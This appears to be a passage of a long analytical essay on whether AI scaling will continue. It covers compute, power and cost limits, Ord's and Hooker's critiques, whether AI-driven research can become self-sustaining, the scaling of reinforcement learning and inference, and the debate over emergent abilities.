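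Before then, developers can still enlarge their final training runs by experimenting less. OpenAI, for example, could have done a much larger final run in 2024, when it used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. There are few reliable figures on the training compute of models released since 2024, so outsiders can't be sure that the fivefold trend has continued.

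Electricity is a harder limit. In *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the power needed for the largest training run would grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year and reach 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. Power needs grow more slowly than compute because newer chips do more calculation per watt and developers spread training over more time. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI found that power and chip production were the tightest constraints, but still expected a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to be feasible by 2030, four times the compute at which Villalobos expects public text to run out.

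Those projections are about what engineers could build, but in 2026 part of the obstacle is political. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of the year, according to *The Economist*, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, about what Anthropic alone would spend on compute and infrastructure in two years at its present rate. The cancellations have therefore slowed the build-out but are nowhere near stopping it.

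Money sets a more distant limit. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. If it kept rising at that rate, a single run would cost about 1% of present American output by around 2034. So far revenue has grown quickly enough to encourage the spending. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculates that the frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But as Cunningham and colleagues point out, investors pay for much of the expansion. Those investors could lose confidence long before the economy ran out of money.

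If one of these limits took hold, progress would slow rather than stop. Multiplying compute by a given factor always brings the same step along the curve, so the pace depends on the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If growth in training compute fell from fivefold to twofold a year, progress would continue at log 2 / log 5, or 43%, of the earlier pace. A hundredfold increase in compute would take 6.6 years instead of 2.9.

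Better algorithms would partly offset slower growth in compute. If they kept cutting the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, effective compute would grow sixfold a year instead of fifteenfold, and progress would continue at 66% of the earlier pace.

### Ord's scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that scaling has been impressive relative to the time it took but very unimpressive relative to the resources it used. GPT-3 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. He argues that people in most fields would take it as a bad sign if they needed 70 times the resources for each visible improvement.

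His main calculation starts from Kaplan's exponent for compute, which implies that halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. The corresponding powers are about 11 for data and 13 for parameters, so halving the loss takes around 2,000 times the data or 8,000 times the parameters when nothing else limits the model. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the computation it needed rose as the 20th power of the quality of the answer.

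The arithmetic is right, but the figure of a million depends on measuring loss from zero instead of from the floor. Hoffmann's formula puts the floor at 1.69, so no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, but halving the part above the floor takes about 100 times the compute. The floor is also why Hoffmann's curve bends away from a power law, though Ord takes the bend as a sign of even worse scaling.

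The size of an improvement also depends on the unit used to measure it. Ord gives the example of a fall in loss from 6 to 3, which he describes as doubling accuracy. A loss of 6 corresponds to choosing among about 400 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3 to choosing among about 20. Measured by the number of choices, the same change is a twentyfold improvement, but neither figure measures how much the better model is worth to a buyer.

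Ord agrees that the financial value of a model may rise much faster than its loss falls, and that a system able to replace more than half of human labour would justify enormous costs. He suggests that the early believers in scaling were impressed because AI projects were still so small that a rich company could multiply their budgets thousands of times. His argument establishes that progress through compute alone quickly becomes expensive, but not that the expense is a mistake.

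More efficient algorithms are a partial answer. At Ord's figure of fourfold growth a year, compute takes ten years to increase a millionfold. If algorithms also cut the compute needed for the same result to a third each year, the same effective increase takes about five and a half years. Ord replies that this reduces the compute needed without changing the exponent. That is true, but a two-thirds reduction every year still matters a good deal for spending.

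A stronger objection is that the savings may depend on scaling. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to tenfold a year. They also report that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), found larger gains for big models. For pretraining, the gains were about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold for small models. In the extreme case, a better algorithm would be useless until a developer had enough compute to use it. A shortage of chips would then slow algorithmic progress too, and the 66% in the calculation above would be too optimistic.

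### Hooker's case against relying on scale

Sara Hooker, who formerly led research at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between compute and performance has become loose and unpredictable. Newer small models often beat older large ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model from Abu Dhabi released the year before. She also points out that researchers can remove many of a network's parameters after training with little loss of performance, and that models spend much of their capacity on rare cases. She sees these as signs that models learn wastefully, and would put more effort into data quality, better training methods and new architectures.

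Comparing only parameters exaggerates the waste. Llama 3 8B has 22 times fewer parameters than Falcon 180B, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, over four times as many as Falcon. Its training took about a fifth of Falcon's compute, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is still a large saving in under a year, but part of the small model's success came from scaling up data. Within the same generation, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 also performed better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

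Hooker's examples show that the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year, so a policy that uses compute to measure capability will go out of date. They are weaker evidence that extra compute has stopped helping, because a developer with a better training method can usually scale that up too.

### Falling prices and rising costs

Falling prices also complicate the argument about returns. In *The Price of Progress* (November 2025), Gundlach and colleagues compared past and present prices for running models on benchmarks and found that the price of a given score had fallen five- to tenfold a year. Some of this came from competition and cheaper hardware. To exclude these effects, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, and adjusted for the fall in hardware prices. They attributed the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

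They also warned that much of the progress on hard benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each further unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. These results are compatible, because an existing ability gets cheaper every year even though the next one costs more to create.

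Falling prices answer much of Ord's complaint for users, but they can both help and hurt developers. If the price of a given ability falls fivefold in a year, a company that spent a billion dollars to reach it has to earn the money back quickly, or sell far more of it as the price falls. The revenue figures suggest that the leading companies have expanded sales so far, but they do not show whether each model earned back its cost.

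### Whether AI research can sustain itself

Ord mentions that developers might escape poor returns through recursive self-improvement. If scaling produces systems that can do AI research, those systems might find better algorithms faster than people do, and then build even better researchers. In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that this loop is real but would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He doubts the returns, but still expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies.

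Naam's best evidence comes from OpenAI's own records of research work. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length barely changed in the first seven months of 2026. On coding tests run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, the equivalent figure for a leading model was three hours. Naam admits that the two sets of tasks aren't comparable. The flat trend may also hide some progress, because researchers who trust a model more may give it harder tasks.

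In a second post in October, Naam cited another OpenAI figure, that its researchers were each using 124 times as many tokens but running only 1.6 times as many experiments. If a power law connected the two, the exponent would be about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take around a thousand times as many tokens. But experiments also need chips, so the small increase in experiments may partly reflect a chip shortage.

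Naam doesn't think running more copies of a model solves the problem. In models of an intelligence explosion, doubling the number of researchers typically at least doubles the rate of discovery, and in one from 2026 it multiplies the rate by 2.6. Naam finds that in experiments, a group of agents' ability to solve harder problems grows logarithmically with the number of agents, or more slowly. With logarithmic growth, going from a thousand agents to a million adds only as much as going from one to a thousand. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues similarly that more agents bring more repetition and friction. Both arguments have to be reconciled with OpenAI's announcement that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in 88 hours. The result shows that a large group can do remarkable work, but not how much worse a smaller group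 would have done.

Cunningham and colleagues put the dispute into a formula. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. It requires

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of ability) × (extra ability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last term at 6.5 because the index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model one point better would have to make research about 15% more productive.

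For the actual figure, they used the fourfold increase in productivity that Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026. The models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, so the reported gain is about 9% per point. The product of the three terms is then about 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires.

That looks much closer to the threshold than Naam's five to ten times, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In the same formula, those gains make the loop 3.6 to 7.3 times too weak, which overlaps with Naam's range. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore depends on how far one trusts people's reports of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues also believe the middle term is rising, and do not rule out crossing the threshold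 soon.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. At a strength of 0.56, each improvement leads to another 0.56 times as large, then to one 0.31 times as large as the original, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original improvement. AI could therefore more than double the effect of growing research inputs, even if it couldn't keep the acceleration going by itself.

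After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast) as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though METR treated those informal answers as very weak evidence.

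This counts against Naam's claim that progress had not yet accelerated. So does Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by models trained to reason at length. The report doesn't refute his main claim, because Anthropic's compute and staff kept growing and it cannot show that progress would have continued to accelerate without that growth. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports some critics' objection that Anthropic's progress seems to come from compute spending that is growing even faster than the progress.

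People who expect further acceleration think models will soon gain the abilities they lack. Dwarkesh Patel, in an argument Noahpinion quotes, compares AI research to mathematics because both reward persistence in trying many ideas, and in mathematics models went from failing at simple sums to solving a famous problem in a few years. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, points to the length of tasks at which models succeed half the time, which rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, and the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz extrapolates from METR's report to full recursive self-improvement in perhaps less than a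 year.

Such extrapolations assume that AI can speed up every part of research. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which training a model involves two processes that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, the total would only halve, and AI could reduce it no further. They also think AI could get rapidly better at research on algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving as much at the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Gains on METR's measure may not carry over to those abilities either, because it too consists of tasks that are easy to check.

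METR looked for the shortages that sceptics expect and saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, Infobae reports, but it had changed its mind several times during the investigation and had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic had removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster.

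## Doubts confined to pretraining

Someone can believe that more pretraining will bring little improvement and still expect rapid progress from other uses of compute. This view became prominent in November 2024, when three news organisations reported within a week that companies were disappointed with the next generation of language models they were building.

### The reports of late 2024

The Information published first, under the headline "OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows". According to passages quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, OpenAI employees who tried Orion, the model meant to follow GPT-4, found it better than earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One employee said it might not beat earlier models at coding.

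Reuters followed with *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), which cited three people who described delays and disappointing results at the major companies. The reporters also paraphrased Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, as telling them that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. They quoted him directly only as saying that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery" and that it mattered more than ever to scale the right thing.

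In Bloomberg's report, which NDTV carried, two people said that OpenAI's Orion model had missed the company's targets and, as of late summer, did badly on coding questions it had not been trained on. Three people said that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. One person said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had beaten its predecessor on tests, but by less than its size and cost warranted.

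All of these claims compare a model with what its makers had hoped for, and none is about loss. Orion's loss could have matched the power law's prediction exactly and its answers still disappointed its testers. The sources also gave different explanations. Two of Bloomberg's blamed a shortage of data, saying that Orion had seen too little code in training. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, accepted that companies had trained larger models and held them back, but pointed out that technical failures could explain some of the delays. They thought it was too early to declare this kind of scaling dead.

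The companies' leaders disagreed with the more pessimistic interpretations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "There is no wall". Dario Amodei called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing, though he was not certain. Both men ran companies that depended on investors' faith in scaling. Narayanan and colleagues and The Obsolete Newsletter both noted that Sutskever had the opposite incentive, because his new company had far less money than its rivals and needed investors to believe it could compete without matching their compute.

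In December, at the NeurIPS research conference in Vancouver, Sutskever said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". His reason was that compute keeps growing while data does not, because "we have but one internet" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). The Decoder adds that he compared training data to fossil fuel. His prediction concerned the supply of data, whereas his earlier claim to Reuters of a plateau was about results already seen. He was not sceptical about AGI, since he said in the same talk that superintelligent machines "obviously" lie ahead. He expected progress to come partly from data that models generate and from models that weigh several answers before choosing one.

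### How reinforcement learning raises performance

OpenAI had already released a preview of such a model, o1, in September 2024. It combined more reinforcement learning with more inference compute.

In a typical reinforcement learning run, the model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. If a right attempt scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. Each right attempt is then 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

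Reinforcement learning uses compute less efficiently than pretraining in one important respect. The model may generate thousands of tokens to receive a single score, whereas pretraining gives it feedback on its prediction of every token.

The largest public study of how these gains grow with compute is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. They held back another 1,000 problems and regularly measured the share of attempts at these that succeeded. A power law fitted this share less reliably than an S-shaped curve:

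R = S + (T − S) / (1 + (M/C)^h)

R is the success rate after training with compute C, and S is the starting rate. T is the ceiling the rate would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and h sets how steeply the curve rises.

In one comparison, h was about 2 for the team's best recipe. With h = 2, the model has made 10% of its total gain at a third of M, 50% at M and 90% at three times M. Thus 80% of the gain comes within a ninefold increase in compute.

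When compute C is far above M, the gap to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−h), which is also a power law. Reinforcement learning and pretraining differ mainly in how fast they approach their limits. With h = 2, ten times the compute cuts the remaining gap to a hundredth of its size. In pretraining, a hundred times the compute only about halves the distance to the floor on Hoffmann's formula. The comparison is loose because a success rate and a loss are different quantities, but it suggests that reinforcement learning on a fixed model and a fixed set of problems improves quickly and then has little left to gain.

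The fitted ceiling for the best recipe was 0.61, give or take 0.02, so further training with that recipe should not bring the 8-billion-parameter model much above a 61% success rate on those problems. But the ceiling moved when the team changed the method. In one test, calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer attempts and larger batches of problems also raised it. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The study therefore doesn't establish a ceiling for reinforcement learning in general, and its results suggest that a better pretrained model also makes the later training more productive.

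The team's forecasts cover a short range. In their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and correctly predicted the next 50,000, which is only a doubling. OpenAI, by contrast, reported predicting GPT-4's pretraining loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a short training run may not reveal whether gains will level off. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series for 200 steps, then fitted the results with both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The straight line has no ceiling, yet the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When training continued to nearly twice the compute, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code flattened as the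 S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics. Meta has also reported straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model, but a straight line over a limited range can't rule out a ceiling at higher compute.

Cheng and colleagues also examined how the training changes a model's answers. On many mathematics tests, reinforcement learning raised the chance that a single attempt would succeed, but the trained model solved fewer problems than the original when each was given 1,024 attempts per problem. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. In 12.7% of its answers, the model trained on mathematics used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, though 16 attempts can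 easily miss a rare strategy.

They conclude that a change in how often a model uses each of the strategies it already has could explain results in both directions. If reinforcement learning mostly does this, its gains depend on what the model learned in pretraining, and a plateau in pretraining would eventually limit those gains too.

### How inference compute raises performance

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer a hard question immediately, it must do all the work within a few tokens. If it writes out its reasoning first, each line becomes part of the text it uses to predict what comes next, so it can break the problem into steps, detect a mistake and try another approach. Reinforcement learning teaches models to use this extra length well, so developers usually scale reinforcement learning and reasoning length together.

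Another method is to make many attempts and choose the best. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 5% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt, it has a 40% chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts and a 99.4% chance in a hundred. But someone or something has to recognise the right answer. If a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, the first answer it accepts will be right only 51% of the time, however many attempts the model makes. Narayanan and colleagues found that with slightly imperfect checkers, more attempts can even lower performance, which peaked at about ten attempts in many realistic versions of a coding task.

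For this reason, they expected inference compute to help most in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and much less in writing or translation. Longer reasoning cannot supply idioms that a model hasn't learned. Early results for o1 matched this, with large gains in mathematics and physics and almost none in English.

Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds per hand had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times bigger and training it 100,000 times longer. But poker has fixed rules, and a program can calculate how its options would play out, so there is little reason to expect inference compute to replace as much training compute on open questions.

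OpenAI's chart for o1 showed accuracy on a mathematics contest rising in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of compute, both for reinforcement learning and for inference. The Obsolete Newsletter pointed out that this means each equal gain requires several times as much compute as the last. The pretraining power law has the same drawback, but a developer pays for training once and for inference every time someone uses the model. OpenAI charged six times as much per token for o1 as for GPT-4o, and o1 also wrote more tokens per answer.

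### Ord's case and Epoch AI's reply

Toby Ord's scaling paradox concerned pretraining, but he has since extended the argument to both newer uses of compute. In *Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart* (2025), he warns that a logarithmic axis makes progress look steady while costs rise exponentially.

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) uses OpenAI's o1 chart to compare how accuracy rises with inference compute and with reinforcement learning compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is roughly half as steep, so matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute takes the square of that increase, or 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. Ord also cites estimates that 100 times the pretraining compute,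 about one GPT generation, improves performance as much as 1,000 times the inference compute. By the same rule, a gain of that size would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

He thinks that developers have already made one increase of about that size, and that it added little to total training compute because they started from almost nothing. Khatri and colleagues cite figures showing that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten would raise that model's total training compute by about a third. A second tenfold increase would multiply the total by about 3.5, and a third increase would multiply it by about 8. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, so the period when such increases added little to the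 total may not have lasted long.

Ord took his slopes from a single OpenAI chart, which covers one contest and doesn't give the amounts of compute. His straight lines also differ from the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues found, which rises faster at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Neither result supports the hope that scaling up reinforcement learning with a fixed recipe will keep producing steady gains. But changes to the recipe can raise the ceiling, and Ord's calculation doesn't account for them.

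Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast and that there is little public data on reinforcement learning. If prices keep falling five- to tenfold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found, an answer that costs $100 today will cost $1 in two to three years. This is a good reply to the worry that reasoning models will stay too expensive to use. It is a weaker reply to the worry that developers can't afford to reach the next level of ability, because they have to pay for long reasoning before the price has fallen.

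### What happened after the reports

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and most reviewers considered it a modest gain. Altman had warned that it would not top the benchmarks. It scored 36.7% on a mathematics contest, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, but o3-mini, a smaller model trained to reason, scored 87.3%. On doctoral-level science questions, GPT-4.5 scored 71.4%, GPT-4o 53.6% and o3-mini 79.7%. OpenAI charged developers 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's output as for GPT-4o's, and stopped offering them GPT-4.5 within five months.

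These scores show that a larger pretraining run brought a clear improvement, and that OpenAI had found a much cheaper way to do better on mathematics. The disappointment may have come partly from the comparison with earlier generations. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. On a logarithmic scale, that is only a little over half of the 70-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Employees who expected another jump as large were therefore expecting more than the power law predicted.

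GPT-5 followed in August 2025. In *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (September 2025), Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 had probably used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, which would be a first for a major GPT release. It argued that OpenAI could gain more at that point by adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model than by pretraining a bigger one. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because reinforcement learning would soon need a lot of compute too, and predicted that training compute would probably rise again with GPT-6.

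Meanwhile, overall progress did not slow. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model, which allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. Its scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 fixed at 150. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The pace then held at about 14 to 16 points a year up to September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

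This is strong evidence against a general wall, at least in what benchmarks measure, but weak evidence about pretraining, because the index scores finished systems without separating the effects of each training stage. Reasoning models do not fully explain the faster trend either, since it begins about five months before o1 appeared. The fitted date may be slightly off, or developers may already have been improving their data and training methods.

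Some developers have since reported renewed gains from pretraining. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind wrote that the jump from the previous version was "as big as we've ever seen", and credited improvements to both pretraining and the training that follows it. He gave no figures, and a better method could have produced the jump without a larger training run.

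Sutskever accepted part of this. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, published the same month, he said that Gemini's developers appeared to have found a way to get more out of pretraining, though he was relying on online posts. He still thought that data would run out and that the field was returning to research. A year earlier, he had told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling, but he now dated it to 2020–2025 and placed an age of research before it. His central claim was also milder. He had previously described a plateau, but now said that multiplying the present scale by 100 would make a difference, though he did not believe that it would transform everything.

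### Did scaling move, or did a new method rescue it?

On one reading, scaling has moved from pretraining to a new input. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* argues that pretraining is only one part of AI development, so a plateau there need not stop progress elsewhere. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, spoke of a "second scaling law" for inference. The Information's original report, as quoted in The Digital Insider's *OpenAI faces diminishing returns with latest AI model*, had already suggested that work after pretraining might follow "a different type of scaling law".

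On the other reading, the old method failed and a new one replaced it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of pure scaling, argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that it had not worked. He cited Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 but still made basic mistakes. He expected inference compute to help for a while on some problems, mainly in mathematics and coding, but not to make the models reliable. The index has since risen far more than his phrase "mild improvements" suggests, though he would question how much such benchmarks measure.

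Narayanan and colleagues gave a more precise reason to treat the change as a break with the past. With pretraining, developers only had to increase the model size, data and compute, and nearly every ability improved. There are many inference methods, however, and which of them works depends on the problem. For example, the team tested o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model, as agents that had to reproduce published research. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38% and o1-mini scored 24%. The team guessed that reasoning models had not yet practised with tools during their reinforcement learning and that developers could fix this fairly easily. Agents have improved rapidly since then, which suggests that the team was right, but each fix of this kind takes research as well as compute.

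Both readings fit the experiments by Khatri and colleagues. A recipe with a ceiling of 0.52 could never reach 0.61 with more compute, so the gain required a change of method. The improved recipe then needed a great deal of compute to approach its higher ceiling. Similarly, Hoffmann's team had to correct Kaplan's pretraining recipe before developers could scale it efficiently. Sutskever himself found the boundary unclear and said of reinforcement learning, "I wouldn't even call it scaling."

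The choice of words matters mostly for forecasts. If scaling has moved to new inputs, developers who keep buying compute should keep making progress at about the present pace. If a new method rescued scaling, progress will slow once reinforcement learning nears its limits, unless researchers find another method in time, which nobody can predict by extrapolating a curve.

To decide between these forecasts, outsiders would need to know how much compute each leading model used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, and how well it performs at a fixed amount of inference compute. There are no public estimates of the training compute used for the closed frontier models of 2026. Outsiders can see that the index has kept rising, but they can't tell how much of the rise came from larger pretraining runs, more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or better methods.

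## Doubts that lower loss brings new abilities

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that no one had found a law linking lower loss to more useful models. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, they said, which hardly matters to users, who care whether bigger models gain new abilities. Bigger models had done so up to then, but they argued that no measured regularity gave grounds for confidence that this would continue.

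Narayanan and Kapoor also suggested why new abilities might stop appearing. Models may mostly learn tasks that their training text already contains, in which case more text will stop helping once it adds no new kinds of task. They considered the evidence incomplete but leaned towards this view.

Believers in scaling reply that good prediction requires understanding. To predict what follows "347 + 586 =", for example, a model has to add. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this the compression hypothesis. It holds that a model that predicts new text well cannot have memorised it, so the model must have learned something about the process that produced the text. They cite some support, including a finding that a language model playing the board game Othello represented the board internally and used this representation to choose its moves.

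Even if the hypothesis is right, loss is a poor guide to particular abilities because it averages over all tokens. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum. If the probability a model gives those answers rises from 0.001 to 1, its loss falls by only 0.000007. The model has learned arithmetic, but nobody could see the change on a loss curve.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

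The best-known evidence that abilities don't follow the smooth loss curve is in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. It collects published results from five families of models, mostly on tests that show the model a few solved examples before a new question.

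On a test of short sums, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

Another of their cases suggests that sceptics could mistake a lack of scale for a flaw in a model's design. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected its design was the cause and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. The largest of Google's PaLM models later beat chance with a design like GPT-3's and about eight times the compute. However, the next smaller PaLM model had used roughly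 a tenth as much compute as the largest, so a gradual improvement between the two would also have looked like a jump.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued that most such jumps come from how researchers score answers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), they examined 29 metrics and found no emergence on 25. The other four were harsh, such as exact match, which gives no credit for an answer with a single wrong digit.

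For example, if a model adds two four-digit numbers whose sum has five digits, and gets each digit right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, exact-match accuracy goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. In a chart from the Stanford paper, reproduced in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), GPT-3's accuracy jumps while its edit distance (the number of changes needed to correct the answer) improves more gradually.

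Schaeffer and his colleagues also tested the explanation in reverse. Nobody had reported emergent abilities in image models, which developers normally score with metrics that give partial credit. When the team scored image models with all-or-nothing metrics, sudden jumps appeared there too.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. For six of their tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a model to get a long answer entirely right. The scoring can also explain some of these jumps. If the right option's probability rises from 0.28 to 0.32 while the most likely wrong option stays at 0.30, the model switches to the right answer and its score on that question goes from 0 to 1.

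They also objected that the smooth fall in loss on a task did not let them predict the scale at which the score would rise, and this objection is harder to answer. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that if AGI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming", but this would require knowing in advance which smooth measure to watch and what value of it makes a system useful. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a smooth metric would make abilities predictable, but thought such metrics were hard to find for tasks that combine several skills.

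Some jumps may be real. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions evidence of emergence on continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a reorganisation inside the model. These measures describe the text that small models produce, so the jumps are weak evidence about the abilities of large models.

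### Thirty steps in a row

The arithmetic of exact match also applies to any task where a single mistake means failure. If a task needs 30 correct steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 74% of the time. An improvement of nine percentage points per step therefore takes the model from nearly useless to fairly dependable for its user.

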